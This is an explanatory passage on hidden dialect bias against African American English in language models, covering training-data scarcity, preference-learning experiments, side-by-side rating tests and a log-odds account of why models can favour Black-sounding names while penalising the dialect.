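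Plenty of evidence shows that people are still prejudiced against African American English (AAE). In an experiment published in 2024 and cited by Hofmann and colleagues, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when he used AAE than when he used standard English. Other studies found that landlords discriminated against callers who sounded Black, and that AAE speakers earned less than people who spoke standard English, including Black Americans. People also parody the dialect on the web, in what linguists call "mock Ebonics".

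Parody could have a large effect because genuine AAE is rare in training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites estimates by Deas and co-workers that AAE appears in only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets, partly because quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately often. A model may therefore learn much of what it associates with AAE speakers from people who imitate or complain about them. This is a conjecture, because no one has traced the stereotype to particular documents.

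The Princeton surveys were about race, not dialect, so they cannot show how students in the 1930s or the 2000s would have judged these tweets. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by having present-day readers read the same tweets and choose from the same adjectives. If their choices resembled the models', there would be no need to attribute the stereotype to the 1930s. Researchers could also give passages of dialect, spelled as in old books, to talkie-1930 and its web-trained twin. If the stereotype were equally strong in the twin, that would show that a model can learn it from recent text.

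### Changing the training and the test

Hofmann and colleagues mostly tested finished models. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues instead trained the base model Llama 3 8B with three preference-learning methods, using a public dataset of human judgements about which answers are more helpful or less harmful. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of hidden bias much, and neither did longer training or other preference datasets. Translating the preference data into AAE shifted the model's associations somewhat but left the pattern in place. The results were similar for a Mistral base model, which started with a different pattern. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that hidden bias forms in pretraining. However, they trained only a small set of added parameters, and training all the parameters might have had more effect.

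Llama 3's bias also differed from that of the older models. The model associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. It therefore treated the dialects differently, but did not simply reproduce the views of 1933. Its associations with jobs were more conventional. In unrelated tweets, almost every version linked AAE with less prestigious work.

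Barnhart and colleagues disagree with Hofmann and colleagues about open bias. In their tests, the traits linked with African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model, even when the prompt stated the person's race. These measurements are less reliable than those for dialect, because they rely on only a few words for each race, while the dialect tests can use thousands of tweets. We therefore cannot assume that every base model has a favourable open stereotype.

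Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether hidden bias grows when a model compares two people directly. Three post-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4) rated the paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They rated each tweet separately in one test and saw both versions together in another. The researchers measured the bias as

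d = average difference between paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences.

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated tweets separately, they favored standard English on nearly every trait, but the effects were often small. The effect for articulateness was among the largest, at about 0.6 to 0.7. In the side-by-side test, the bias was stronger for most traits. The increase was greatest in DeepSeek-V3, whose effects grew by 52 percent on average and were large for every trait except determination. Some other Llama versions did not show a consistent increase in hidden bias.

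Naming the dialects in the side-by-side test increased the bias further in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that open bias is milder than hidden bias. But Hofmann and colleagues stated a person's race and provided no dialect text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues kept the dialect text and labelled it. A model could associate the word "Black" with favourable traits and still give lower ratings to a text labelled as African American English.

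### How a model can favour a name but not a dialect

Recent assistants often favour candidates with Black-sounding names, or show no clear racial preference. This is compatible with prejudice against AAE because the two kinds of test vary different things. In a typical hiring audit, both candidates have the same résumé in standard English and only the names differ. In the dialect tests, the wording differs and there are no names. If the effects simply add up, then for two equally qualified candidates

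log odds of choosing the Black candidate = effect of the name + effect of the dialect.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a Black candidate's name adds 0.10 to the log-odds of being chosen over an equally qualified White candidate, and that writing in AAE subtracts 0.30. A Black candidate who writes in standard English would have odds about 11 percent better than even. One who writes in AAE would have a total of −0.20, or odds about 18 percent worse than even. An audit that changed only the names and kept the dialect the same would show a preference for Black candidates, whichever dialect the résumés used.

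The two effects can have opposite signs because a model learns them from different material. A prompt that includes a name or states a race resembles the cases in articles about discrimination and in developers' safety examples, many of which call for equal treatment. A prompt with dialect features resembles informal writing, parody and text that teachers or editors would correct. Post-training may even reinforce the penalty for dialect. Haq and Saldías cite research by Mire and co-workers, which found that reward models often preferred standard English to AAE.

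Most applicants write their résumés in standard English, so the dialect penalty would seldom affect a first screening. It is more likely to matter when software reads interview transcripts or applicants' social media posts, where people speak and write more naturally.
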